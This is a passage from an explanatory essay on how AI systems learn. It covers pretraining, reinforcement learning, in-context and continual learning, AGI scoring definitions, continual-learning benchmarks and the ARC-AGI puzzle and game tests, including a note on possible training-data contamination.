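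Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) takes a less demanding position. They argue that AI has already taken much of what it can from human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that agents will now improve mainly through their own experience. They want rewards to come from the consequences of an action. For example, people should score a cake recipe after tasting the cake, whereas today raters often score it after only reading the recipe. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. AlphaProof is good evidence that experience can take a system far beyond its human data, but because it started with human proofs, it is weak evidence that a system can do without human data.

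### Learning how the world works

In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Most of the cake was unsupervised learning, the icing was supervised learning and the cherry was reinforcement learning. He later replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised". He based the comparison on how much information a learner gets from each mode. He estimated that a reward gives it a few bits now and then, a label gives it 10 to 10,000 bits per example, and predicting parts of a video gives it millions. A reward in the form of a one-to-five-star rating, for example, can carry at most about 2.3 bits.

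These numbers help explain why learning from reward alone is slow, but they don't measure how useful the information is. A video of a simmering pot contains millions of bits about steam, most of them useless to a cook. A one-star rating for the soup contains far less information, but it may be the cook's only sign that the soup is too salty.

LeCun and his co-authors argued for self-supervised learning in their 2026 proposal for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They reasoned that a system that must adapt quickly to many tasks needs general knowledge to start from, and that supervised learning can't supply enough of it because large, reliable sets of labels rarely exist outside carefully prepared benchmarks. Self-supervised learning can supply it, they argued, because it works on any data with internal structure. They thought this knowledge should take the form of a world model, which predicts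 how a situation will change, because a system that can simulate an action can plan for a task it has never tried.

Goldfeder and colleagues don't think that predicting text or pixels is the best way to build such a model. They think a system should instead predict a compact description, such as whether a pot will boil over, because the exact pattern of bubbles is unpredictable and unimportant. They add that errors grow when a language model generates one token after another. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that 100 steps are all correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This calculation assumes that the model never corrects a mistake, but models that check their own work can do so.

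The step about labels is convincing. Goldfeder and colleagues cite image-recognition experiments to show that self-supervision can match supervision even where labels are plentiful, but those experiments typically used labels afterwards to teach the network the categories. Dreamer 4, one of the systems they recommend as a model for prediction, learns a world model from recordings and then trains an agent inside it with reinforcement learning. These examples support self-supervised learning as the first stage of training, but they don't show that it makes the later stages unnecessary. Goldfeder and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they reject any single paradigm for AI.

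Suomala and Kauttonen (2022), in *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence*, also argued for combining learning modes. They say people build models of the world by observing it, which corresponds to self-supervised learning, and by acting on it, which corresponds to reinforcement learning. They also stress what people are born with. Infants can predict from a few examples whether a tower of blocks will fall, whereas a network called PhysNet needed 100,000 to 200,000 scenes.

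### How developers train current models

Developers of the leading language models use several learning modes in sequence, although the stages sometimes overlap.

| Stage | What the model learns from | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicting very large amounts of text and other data | Knowledge, language and in-context learning |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of good responses | The habit of answering and following instructions |
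| Reinforcement learning from ratings | Judgements of which response is better, usually passed through a second model trained to predict them | Responses that people prefer |
| Reinforcement learning from checkable answers | Automatic checks, such as whether a program runs or a sum is right | Longer and more reliable reasoning |

A model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Fine-tuning and training on human ratings change this with little computation compared with pretraining. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights and this extra training to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

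*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, tested whether a pretrained model could skip supervised examples and go straight to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It began to write longer solutions and go back over its steps, which nobody had shown it how to do. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek put some supervised examples back into the training of the released version.

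The experiment removed one learning mode and kept two. Researchers disagree about whether the remaining two do different jobs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. If Raschka is right, a model has already learned nearly everything through prediction before reinforcement learning begins.

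### What reinforcement learning adds

Comparisons between released models suggest that the stages after pretraining matter a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities, while o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also differed little in pretraining. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came after pretraining.

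But developers changed several things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures when models that reason before answering appeared. The fourth, which allowed only five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The reasoning models had more reinforcement learning and also used more computing power on each answer, so comparing finished products can't separate the effects of these changes.

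In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at those it already has. They took a pretrained model and a copy that had also had reinforcement learning on mathematics, and gave each 1,024 attempts at all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME. Both models solved 19 of the problems at least once, only the pretrained model solved another four, and neither solved the remaining seven. The copy solved no problem that the original didn't, but it did much better on a first attempt, so reinforcement learning seemed to have made it more reliable at things it could already do.

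Those four problems should be treated with some caution because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right answer. But the researchers read the model's working for some of the hardest problems and found correct solutions, so luck can't explain everything. Reinforcement learning also has a practical benefit, since it can make correct answers more frequent. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts may have the ability in some sense, but it is too unreliable for most uses.

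A cleaner experiment controls the pretraining data, which is impossible with a model trained on the web. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) did this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* by pretraining small models on artificial arithmetic stories that took two to ten operations to solve. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same length then made the models more reliable but didn't let them solve new ones. With problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised the share they could solve within 128 attempts by up to 42%. Training on much harder problems brought little gain, presumably because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

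They also varied the setting of the stories. When a setting was absent or almost absent from pretraining, reinforcement learning failed to extend the models' reasoning to it. When the setting made up at least 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning succeeded, with gains of up to 60%. These were tiny models on artificial problems, but the results explain why other experiments disagree. Reinforcement learning can build on what a model learned in pretraining, provided the model learned enough there to succeed occasionally.

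### Learning from reward in context

The kitchen robot with frozen weights couldn't learn from its owner's ratings, but a language model with frozen weights might if the ratings are included in its input. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can learn from rewards given in their input in *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each attempt received a numerical score, and the model's next input contained all its earlier attempts and their scores. After 50 rounds, the model solved about 90% of the puzzles. Taking the best of many independent attempts solved only about half, so having more tries can't alone explain the improvement.

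This is learning from reward in use, but of a limited kind, because the model already knew arithmetic and the scores helped it search among things it could do. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris, Foster and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter test, in which only the rewards contained the answer. Models repeatedly chose among a few buttons that gave rewards at different, unknown rates. Many settled on a button too early and never went back to the best one. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when it reasoned step by step and a separate program summarised its results so far.

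These results make the learning-mode definitions harder to apply. A tester who asks whether a model "can learn from reward" could get either answer, depending on the task and on how much help the model has in keeping track. The results also can't establish that the ability comes from prediction, because the models in both experiments had further training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which may have taught them to respond to scores. Running the same experiments on models that had only been pretrained would be more informative.

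### What better prediction shows

If prediction were the source of the other modes, a model's skill at prediction might be a good measure of its general progress. Developers track this skill as pretraining loss. The model reads text it hasn't seen before and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. As Raschka explains, the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 0.9 means that their geometric mean is about 41%.

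In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its pretrained models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times faster. A model with a loss of 0.9 gives the correct next token a probability of 41%, taken as a geometric mean. A year of progress would raise that to 42% at the old rate and to about 48% at the new rate.

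Mowshowitz thinks the improvement is real, though he notes that the sample is small and that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which may affect the comparison with the oldest ones. The cause of the improvement isn't clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied two years of research all at once. Better data may also be part of the cause. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

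Lower loss shows that a model has picked up more of the structure in its data, and Kaplan finds it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss has two faults as a measure of how well the finished model can learn. It leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, so GPT-4o and o3 look the same by this measure. It can also misrepresent what a model can do. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite.

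The loss also depends on both what a model knows and how well it learns. A model may predict a cookbook better because it knows more recipes or because it learns more from the first half of the book. Olsson and colleagues separated the two by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. A model that learns from what it has read should do better at the later point. The difference was about 0.4 in nearly all their models, although the larger ones had a much lower loss overall. An improvement of 0.4 is probably harder for a model that already predicts well, so the larger models may still have been better learners. But a fall in the average loss isn't enough to show that. OpenAI could help by publishing the loss at different points in a text.

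### An experiment that could decide the rest

The evidence supports the modest version of the first claim, that prediction on enough varied text gives a model in-context learning from examples, and some ability to learn from instructions, without any training aimed at either. Training on labels or rewards has also produced in-context learning in smaller networks. A list of learning modes is therefore better read as requirements for the finished system than as instructions for training it. No experiment supports any of the strong versions, and the leading developers' practice is mild evidence against them, since companies that could save a great deal by dropping a training stage have mostly kept every stage.

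To test the strong versions, researchers would have to hold everything fixed except the learning mode. They could build a simulated kitchen where people cook, talk, teach and complain, and train three networks there with the same design and computing power. One network would only predict what it is about to see and hear. Another would act and receive rewards, with no recordings of people to start from, and a third would do both. The researchers would then freeze the weights and count how many demonstrations, instructions or scores each network needed to learn a new dish. If the predictor needed no more than the network trained both ways, prediction would be enough, at least in that kitchen.

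In a second round, the researchers would remove the lessons from the predictor's recordings, so that it saw people cook but never saw anyone being taught. If it could still learn from a teacher, prediction would have produced that ability. If it couldn't, the ability would have come from watching other people learn, and the researchers could put the lessons back gradually to see how many it needs. For the arithmetic models of Zhang, Neubig and Yue, about one example in a hundred was enough for reinforcement learning to develop the skill from there.

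## Whether a system must keep learning after training

A network with frozen weights can learn to cook a dish from demonstrations in its input, but it loses that ability once the demonstrations are no longer there. Most language models have this limitation. A model may spend a day repairing a company's software, do it well, and start the next day with no more information about the company than it had before.

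The definitions disagree about whether a system must keep learning after training. The ability to learn new things once built was the only requirement that all the learning-mode lists shared, and several also ask for learning that builds up over time. Wang's definition, which is about adapting to one's own experience, also suggests that a system must keep learning. Chollet's formula is more lenient. It scores each task separately, so a system that learned every task quickly and then forgot it would score as well as one that remembered. Under a performance definition, forgetting matters only if it makes the system's work worse.

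### Why new training erases old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights. Suppose a tiny model estimates cooking times by adding one number if a dish contains meat and another if it contains beans. Training on cassoulet, which contains both and takes 100 minutes, has set each number to 50. The developer then trains the model on a curry that contains meat but no beans and takes 90 minutes. This raises the number for meat from 50 to 90. The number for beans stays at 50 because the model doesn't use it to estimate the curry. The model is now right about the curry but estimates 140 minutes for cassoulet.

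Setting meat to 90 and beans to 10 would have fitted both dishes. Training on the two together would find those values, but training on the curry alone does nothing to lower the number for beans. In a large network each weight contributes to many skills, so new training can disturb many of them at once.

Besides retraining on saved data, developers can use elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that old tasks depend on most. In the example, the penalty might hold the number for meat at 70, which would leave the model wrong by 20 minutes on both dishes. Researchers call this a trade-off between stability (keeping old knowledge) and plasticity (taking in new knowledge).

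Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem is "totally curable". According to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he would use the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so they have a stake in being right. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* still described language models as "largely static" once deployed.

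### Long context, notes and new weights

The simplest substitute for lasting learning is to keep everything in the model's input (its context). The model then has an exact record of what happened and can reinterpret an old event using a new one. But the record lasts only until the input is full. If a kitchen robot's work produced 50,000 tokens a day, a million-token input would hold 20 days of it. *Continual Learning*, a blog post on AGI, gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

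A model can also write notes, or have another program write them. When a new task arrives, a search program adds the notes that seem relevant to the input. This works fairly well for facts. *Beyond Recall* (2026) lists published scores of 68% to 85% for such memory systems on LongMemEval, which tests recall of facts scattered through a series of conversations. In *GenericAgent* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 with well-organised notes and no special database recalled facts better than dedicated retrieval systems did.

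Notes preserve only what somebody thought to write down and could put into words. As *Beyond Recall* points out, every answer in LongMemEval is something a person literally said in an earlier conversation. A robot's notes could easily record that the customer at table six is allergic to nuts, but it is much harder to write down how dough feels when it is ready or how that customer tends to make decisions.

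Changing the weights could preserve that kind of knowledge. It can turn many experiences into a general skill, which takes up no room in the input and doesn't depend on a search program finding the right note. But the system also risks forgetting what it already knew, and it loses exact detail.

*Nested Learning* (2025) illustrates the loss of detail. It introduces Hope, a design in which some weights keep changing as the model reads. In one test, small models had to find a long random identifier in a text of 16,000 tokens. A standard transformer, which can look back at every token, succeeded 40.8% of the time, while Hope, which has to compress the text, succeeded 24.8%. Compression helped with much longer texts. On a test of reasoning about facts buried in long documents, Hope still did well at 10 million tokens after training on the task, whereas large models such as GPT-4 failed at around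 128,000 to 256,000 tokens without such training.

| Method | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | An exact record, while it fits | Everything, once the input is full or cleared |
| Notes and retrieval | Facts and instructions, indefinitely | Whatever nobody wrote down, and whatever the search misses |
| Weight updates | Skills and general patterns | Exact detail, and sometimes older skills |

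### Memory storage as a tenth of AGI

One prominent definition of AGI explicitly counts lasting memory as part of general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of an "AGI score", and a score of 100% means AGI.

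The definition concerns what one educated person can do, not the combined skills of all educated people. It leaves out physical skills, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it to predict which jobs AI will automate. They published scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
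| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are out of date. OpenAI has released several models since GPT-5, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two. Newer models would very probably score higher on abilities such as vision. It is harder to guess whether they would score anything for storage, which depends partly on how an examiner interprets the rules.

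To test storage, an examiner presents material, gives the system 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then asks about the material in a new session. For example, the system might read a 3,000-word story and later explain the characters' motives, or learn an invented cipher and later use it when somebody mentions its name. Given a list of 10 to 20 words, it should recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives should be right.

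Hendrycks and colleagues also require the examiner to switch off external tools, such as internet search, but they don't specify whether a product's own notes count as an external tool. If they do, a model with frozen weights has almost no way to pass. If the notes are part of the system, an agent that wrote down a phone number on Monday could read it out on Wednesday and earn some of the points. The same model could therefore score zero or well above zero, depending on what the examiner counts as part of the system.

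Hendrycks and colleagues call notes and long inputs "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. Long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Retrieval makes up for unreliable recall and hides the lack of a memory that updates itself with experience. They suggest that a real solution might be a small module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

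"A Definition of AGI" describes long-term memory storage as the ability to "continually learn new information", but eight of the ten points for storage are for recalling things such as faces, stories, films, conversations, phone numbers and diagrams. One point is for applying a user's preferences without a reminder, and one is for carrying out a procedure that someone taught the system earlier. None of the points are for getting better at a job through practice.

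*Continual Learning*, which discusses this definition, also distinguishes storage from continual learning. A system has storage if it can write facts to a memory and read them back. To learn continually, it must also use its experiences to improve its skills and adapt to a changing world. For example, a robot that remembers every complaint about its soup but never changes how it makes the soup has storage but is not learning continually.

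*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a related gap in the definition as a whole. The definition measures how many areas a system covers, but doesn't require the system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. Nobody can quietly narrow the list of ten abilities to suit a particular model, though, because psychologists fixed it in advance.

### An average or a weakest link

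A system that was perfect at everything except storage would score 9 × 10% + 0% = 90%. It would remember nothing from earlier sessions, even though its score sounds very close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say such a system would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", and recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

Khoja, one of their co-authors, goes further in a commentary with Hiscott, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), writing that the whole system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". If so, a simple average is the wrong way to combine the scores, because it lets excellent mathematics make up for having no memory.

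Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an alternative. It uses a family of averages called generalised means:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, and p sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so one very low score pulls down the result. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's final score is the average of M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 falls from 58% (a point above Hendrycks and colleagues' total) to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The system that was perfect at everything except storage would fall from 90% to about 38%.

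The figures depend heavily on how the formula handles a zero. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing zeros with one hundredth would have given about 39%, and one trillionth about 4%. No test of memory is precise enough to tell these values apart. For the same reason, improving a score from zero can greatly increase the geometric mean. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

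Any of these averages gives 100% only to a system that is perfect at everything, so the choice between them matters for measuring progress and for thresholds below 100%. Khoja's forecast, for instance, is for a score above 95%. A system with no storage can't reach that score, but slightly more than half marks for storage can be enough.

Whether storage is the weakest link depends on the length of the task. A robot that keeps no memories from one day to the next can still cook dinner, and a model can translate a letter without remembering last week. But almost every decision in running a restaurant for a year depends on what happened before. An average of the ten scores therefore understates the problem for long tasks, while a weakest-link score overstates it for short ones. Publishing the scores separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, avoids both errors but doesn't produce a single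 overall number.

### How much agents learn from their work

A more direct way to study learning on the job is to give an agent a series of related problems and see whether it improves. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) does this in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. The problems in each field share a hidden structure that the agent can discover only through experience.

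In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with deliberately obscure labels. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent can look things up to 15 times per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer look-ups. An agent that learns how the database works should need fewer look-ups as the series goes on. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

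A strong model might do well on all 40 questions without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also ran each agent with no memory of earlier problems. They measured its gain as:

(average score with experience − average score without) ÷ (best possible score − average score without)

If the best possible score is 1, an agent that averages 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it has a gain of 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. The best agent's gain was about the same.

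| How the agent kept its experience | Model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the input | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% |
| Claude Code, a product that compresses its history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves notes automatically | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% |
| Full history in the input | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% |
| Full history in the input | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% |
| Notes that the model writes itself | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% |
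| Codex, a product that compresses its history | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% |
| ACE, which updates a "playbook" after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% |
| Notes that the model writes itself | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% |

These agents learned something from their work even though their weights never changed. The learning was clearest in sales forecasting, where the best agent had improved by the third problem, and in mapping radio transmitters from repeated scans. In a task about disease studies, the best agent learned almost nothing and seemed to be misled by coincidences in the data. Agents tended to keep early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

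Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE and for notes the model writes itself, but not for Mem0, whose gain with GPT-5.4 was practically the same as the full history's. The benchmark also favors keeping the full history, because each series has at most tens of problems. Over a year of work, the full history wouldn't fit in the model's input, and the agent would have to rely on notes or something better.

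It is hard to say how bad a 25% gain is. Experts checked that the tasks were realistic and learnable, but their checks don't show how much a human worker would gain. The models also date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may learn more. Other researchers are extending the idea to longer and more complex work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), for example, gives agents a series of machine-learning research projects and measures how experience from earlier projects changes how they approach later ones.

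### Experiments with changing weights

Asawa and colleagues didn't test any system that updates its weights as it works. Researchers have usually tested such systems in other ways, such as by measuring how well they predict text or absorb a set of new facts.

Hope is one of the more developed attempts to build a model that keeps learning after training. Its weights are divided into groups that change at different rates. The fast groups adapt to what the model is currently reading, and the slow ones hold longer-lasting knowledge, so new material needn't overwrite everything at once. To test this, researchers modified two Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion weights, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted texts into categories that were introduced in stages, such as 77 kinds of question that customers ask a bank. Hope was more accurate than ordinary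 in-context learning and elastic weight consolidation on all three sets of texts.

A second experiment tested forgetting more directly. The models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang into English from material in their input. When an ordinary model learned one language after the other, its performance fell almost to what it could do from pretraining alone. The version of Hope with three extra levels of memory nearly matched the ordinary model's results from learning each language separately. This is good evidence that the design reduces forgetting, but two languages are far less than a worker learns in a year, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones.

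Several proposals from 2026 add a period of "sleep", in which the model pauses its work to consolidate what it has learned. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), a smaller version of the model passes its knowledge to a larger version with extra weights switched on. The extra weights hold the new knowledge, so the old weights can stay stable. The researchers report that this helped with learning facts, learning from few examples and continual learning.

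*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) describes another design, in which the model has a "sleep" phase that turns recent input into fast-changing weights before the input is cleared. Longer sleep made the model better at recalling and reasoning about the cleared material. But the experiments used artificial tasks, so it remained unclear whether the method would help language models trained on web text to adapt.

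By late 2026, agents could use notes to carry facts between sessions and could improve moderately over a series of related problems. Methods for making lasting changes to a model's weights worked in small models, but the deployed models that Google Research described in October still had fixed knowledge.

### The case for requiring it, and the case against

One argument for requiring continual learning is that people get better at their jobs through experience. A new employee is usually less useful than an equally qualified one with a year's experience, who knows things like which oven runs hot. Sutton and Javed argue more generally for what they call the "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it can only be approximate and needs constant updating.

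This argument strongly supports the claim that a general system must be able to use new experience, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the system's weights must change. A cook who keeps notes about the ovens also benefits from experience, and nobody judges the cook as if the notes didn't exist. If a robot with frozen weights and excellent notes did the job as well as one that updated its weights every night, an owner would have no reason to prefer either.

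Hendrycks and colleagues would object that retrieval is "not a substitute for the holistic, integrated memory" that real learning needs. They may well be right about what notes can achieve. Some memory systems recall most of the facts in LongMemEval, which is evidence that notes can handle much of the storage, but the modest gains in Asawa and colleagues' experiments suggest that notes help much less with learning. If notes improved enough to close that gap, however, the objection would be only to the mechanism, which has no obvious relevance to a definition that scores abilities.

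A definition could require a system to improve with experience without specifying how. It could ask whether a system that has done a job for a year does it better than a fresh copy of the same system. A system could pass by updating its weights, or by keeping notes if the notes are good enough. A system that remembers every complaint about its work but never does the job better would fail.

Even with this requirement, it can be unclear whether a machine is learning or a company is retraining it. Suppose the robot's manufacturer collected the ratings from one kitchen every evening, retrained the robot overnight and returned it before breakfast. The robot would improve steadily, and its owner might never notice the manufacturer's involvement. Whether the robot itself counts as the learner then depends partly on how often the manufacturer retrains it and whether anyone has to supervise the retraining.

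## Whether learning ability can be tested

To find out what a robot can learn without its manufacturer's help, a tester could separate it from the manufacturer for a week, give it something new to learn and score the results. This is harder than testing a skill, because a good score can come from several things besides learning.

### What a learning benchmark needs

Suppose a tester invents a soup, shows a robot three times how to make it, and then asks diners to score the robot's version. The soup has to be new to the robot, or the score may reflect what it already knew. The tester also needs to know the robot's priors, because a robot that has made ten thousand similar soups has less to learn than one that has never cooked. The tester has to count the robot's experience with the new soup, including the three demonstrations and any practice. Having the robot make the soup again a week later,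 after other work, would test retention. To judge whether a score of 7 out of 10 is good, the tester needs scores from people who watched the same three demonstrations. Someone also has to choose a pass mark before seeing the results.

None of the learning definitions provides all six. The lists of learning modes set no limit on experience, Chollet's formula leaves out retention, and Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence does not account for priors. A tester can add a delay, a human comparison or a pass mark to any of these definitions. Priors are much harder to account for, because nobody can list everything a language model has learned from its training data.

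### Puzzles with hidden rules

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to put his definition into practice. Its first version, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle usually has about three pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed area, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid.

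Every puzzle has its own rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are private, so a system shouldn't be able to memorise the answers. The puzzles require only "Core Knowledge", such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting, which children usually have by age four. The example pairs are the only experience a puzzle provides.

Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. According to the 2026 survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, machines stayed below 20% until 2024. The winner of that year's contest reached 53.5% using test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve.

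The second version came out in March 2025. It kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes on average instead of 30 seconds. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and the designers kept only those that at least two people solved. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first version but 3% on the second, where the designers treat any score below 5% as noise.

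By November 2025 the best contest entry had scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. With added software that made it check and revise its answers, it scored 54% at $31 per puzzle, 38 times the cost. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the contest that ended in December 2026, and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* confirms that the puzzles were hidden and the system ran offline.

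### Games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

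The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. If a program that could solve two games was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

A system's score on each level is the number of actions a typical successful human used, divided by the number the system used, then squared. If the human needed 10 actions and the system needed 20, the system gets 25%. If it needed 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so the time a system spends computing between moves doesn't affect its score.

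The Foundation says that humans can solve all of the games. It had ten people try each game and kept the game if at least two of them completed every level. Six or more people completed many of the games, but if only two in ten had completed each one, a typical person would have finished just a fifth of them. The human baseline also leaves out people who failed a level. So a system that scores close to 100% is probably doing better than most individuals would.

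When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the leading models all scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Its score depended heavily on the software around it. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

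| Model | Results from (2026) | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6 Astra's run with the adapter cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 a game. The model used actions more efficiently than people did but cost much more per game. Chollet's definition allows either measure, and the benchmark's designers chose actions.

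### Learning during the test or practising for it

A high score on ARC-AGI could mean that a system learned each rule during the test, or that its developer had trained it on so many similar tasks that little was left to learn. Training on similar tasks clearly contributed to scores on the two puzzle versions. The winning entry of 2025 relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles. Developers can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the correct solutions and repeat the process millions of times.

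The testers gave Gemini 3 Deep Think the grids as numbers and didn't mention colours, but in its reasoning it wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material, but they couldn't tell whether this was deliberate or how much it helped. The public puzzles have been on the web since 2019, so a model could pick up the colours without any special training.

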